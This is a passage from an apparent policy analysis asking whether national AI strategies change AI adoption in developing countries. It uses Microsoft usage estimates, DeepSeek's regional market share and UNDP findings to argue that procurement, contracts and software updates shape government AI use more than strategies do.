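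Microsoft's published estimates for poorer countries go back only to late 2024, too late to show AI use before early strategies such as Rwanda's and Tunisia's. By the OECD's dates, four African countries for which Microsoft gives separate estimates adopted a strategy in 2025: Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Lesotho and Libya. Between the first and second halves of that year, AI use rose by an average of about 0.7 points in those four and 0.9 points in the six African countries without a strategy. The difference could easily be due to chance. It is also far too early to expect an effect, and it is doubtful whether Lesotho and Libya should count as having adopted a strategy.

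AI use grew at almost the same rate in Vietnam, which already had a strategy, and Cambodia, whose strategy was still a draft in June 2026. From the first half of 2025 to early 2026, the share of the population using AI grew by 24.9% in Vietnam and 24.8% in Cambodia, compared with about 18% worldwide. Because Cambodia started from a much lower level, its share rose by about one percentage point, while Vietnam's rose by about five.

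Thailand's AI strategy dates from 2022, but its AI usage rate was only 9.1% in the first half of 2025. It had reached 13.4% by the second quarter of 2026, according to the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026). Twelve of the fifteen fastest-growing economies in Microsoft's data are in Asia, and Microsoft thinks one of the main reasons is that AI models perform better in Asian languages than they used to. That would explain why usage grew at the same time in countries with quite different policies.

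A convincing study would compare countries that adopted a strategy with similar countries that adopted one a year or two later. It would include only countries with their own estimates of AI use and follow them for several quarters before and after they adopted a strategy. If AI use was already rising faster in the early adopters before they had a strategy, the strategy could not have caused that part of the difference. Because a training programme cannot teach anyone without its budget, the study would also need to separate funded strategies from unfunded ones.

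### Which tools people use

Policy might have little effect on total adoption but still influence which AI people use. The clearest regional difference in Microsoft's data is in the use of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that offers a free chatbot and publishes its models for anyone to download. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek's use is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. Its market share is 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia.

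Restrictions on American services partly explain DeepSeek's use in Belarus, Cuba and Russia. In Africa, Microsoft puts more weight on price and promotion. DeepSeek doesn't require a credit card, which many Africans don't have, and Chinese companies such as Huawei have promoted it through partnerships and telecom services. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and is a major investor in OpenAI, so its description of DeepSeek as a tool of Chinese influence deserves some scepticism, though its explanation based on price is more straightforward.

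National AI strategies play little part in this explanation. A company can reach people through a free product and a deal with a phone company whether or not their country has a strategy. A government could influence the outcome by using data protection law to limit what data a chatbot provider may send abroad, or by choosing which assistant to buy for civil servants. Either choice would change which company receives people's data, but not necessarily how many people use AI.

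### How AI enters government offices

Governments do not need a policy to buy AI. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 of the agency's country assessments from 2024 to 2026 and describes how AI enters public systems through purchasing, suppliers' platforms and programmes in particular sectors. UNDP therefore argues that once adoption has begun, assessors should look for what is holding a country back, where it is becoming dependent on suppliers, and which skills it needs to get more public benefit from the systems it has, rather than ask whether it is prepared to start.

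In *Seeing Around the Bend*, UNDP adds that in many places AI arrives before governments have fully put in place the systems to coordinate and evaluate it. In one large example, Uganda's police said in 2019 that they had spent $126 million on a Huawei camera network with facial recognition. Officials at the OECD's workshop in March 2026 said that Uganda was still developing its AI strategy, so the purchase came more than six years before any national policy. Microsoft's figures don't include the cameras.

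The lack of a strategy did not stop the Ugandan police from adopting AI. A strategy might not have changed the terms either, because it binds nobody by itself and many governments exempt security purchases from ordinary disclosure. It would have mattered more to have rules on how long the police may keep the images, who may search them and whether Huawei's engineers have access to them. Those rules belong in the contract or in data protection law.

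UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026) similarly found that many of the most important decisions about AI are made in procurement offices, supplier contracts and software updates, or informally, when civil servants use a tool without guidance. The report draws on workshops and meetings in eleven countries and territories.

AI can also enter government offices through software updates, which are easy to overlook. For example, an update to a tax office's ordinary office program might add an assistant that summarises documents, and clerks might start using it on taxpayers' files. The office has not bought an AI system, so a rule that ministries need approval to buy one would not apply. A contract clause would work better, such as one that requires the supplier to give notice of new AI features and leave them switched off until the office agrees.

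A small government may struggle to get such a clause, because a supplier with millions of customers has little reason to change its standard contract for 500 licences. Several small states could negotiate together, as some already do when they buy medicines. A government can also refuse to buy, though that is a weak threat if its files are already in the supplier's format.

UNDP says procurement emerged as a practical way to steer AI adoption in Trinidad and Tobago. Purchasing rules have an advantage over an AI law there because the finance ministry already has officials who approve contracts and can withhold payment. These officials would need to learn what to look for, but the government would not have to create a new regulator.

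Neither group of countries in UNDP's findings is a random sample. UNDP carried out the 26 assessments where governments wanted them and its programmes had room for them, and it warns that they are not statistically representative. Governments that ask for help with AI are probably more likely to be buying it already. UNDP also offers training and advice on AI strategies, so it benefits from the conclusion that officials lack the skills to manage what they buy. The findings show that unmanaged adoption happens in a varied set of countries, but not how common it is or how much harm it does.

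They also don't show that a national policy would prevent it. Rwanda has had an AI policy since 2022, yet UNDP found in its work there that institutions needed to coordinate more clearly on AI risks and on who should be told when something goes wrong. UNDP also notes that a country can have a strategy and good data infrastructure and fail to act on either, because the officials in charge do not know how to commission or question an AI system.

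Contracts would be a better test of policy than national usage figures. A finance ministry could sample software contracts from the year before a purchasing rule and the year after it, and count how many specify who owns the data, what the system will cost after the first period, and whether the government can end the contract without losing its records. If the proportion rose from 10% to 60% in ministries covered by the rule and stayed at 10% in exempt state companies, the rule probably worked, even if the number of people using AI did not change.
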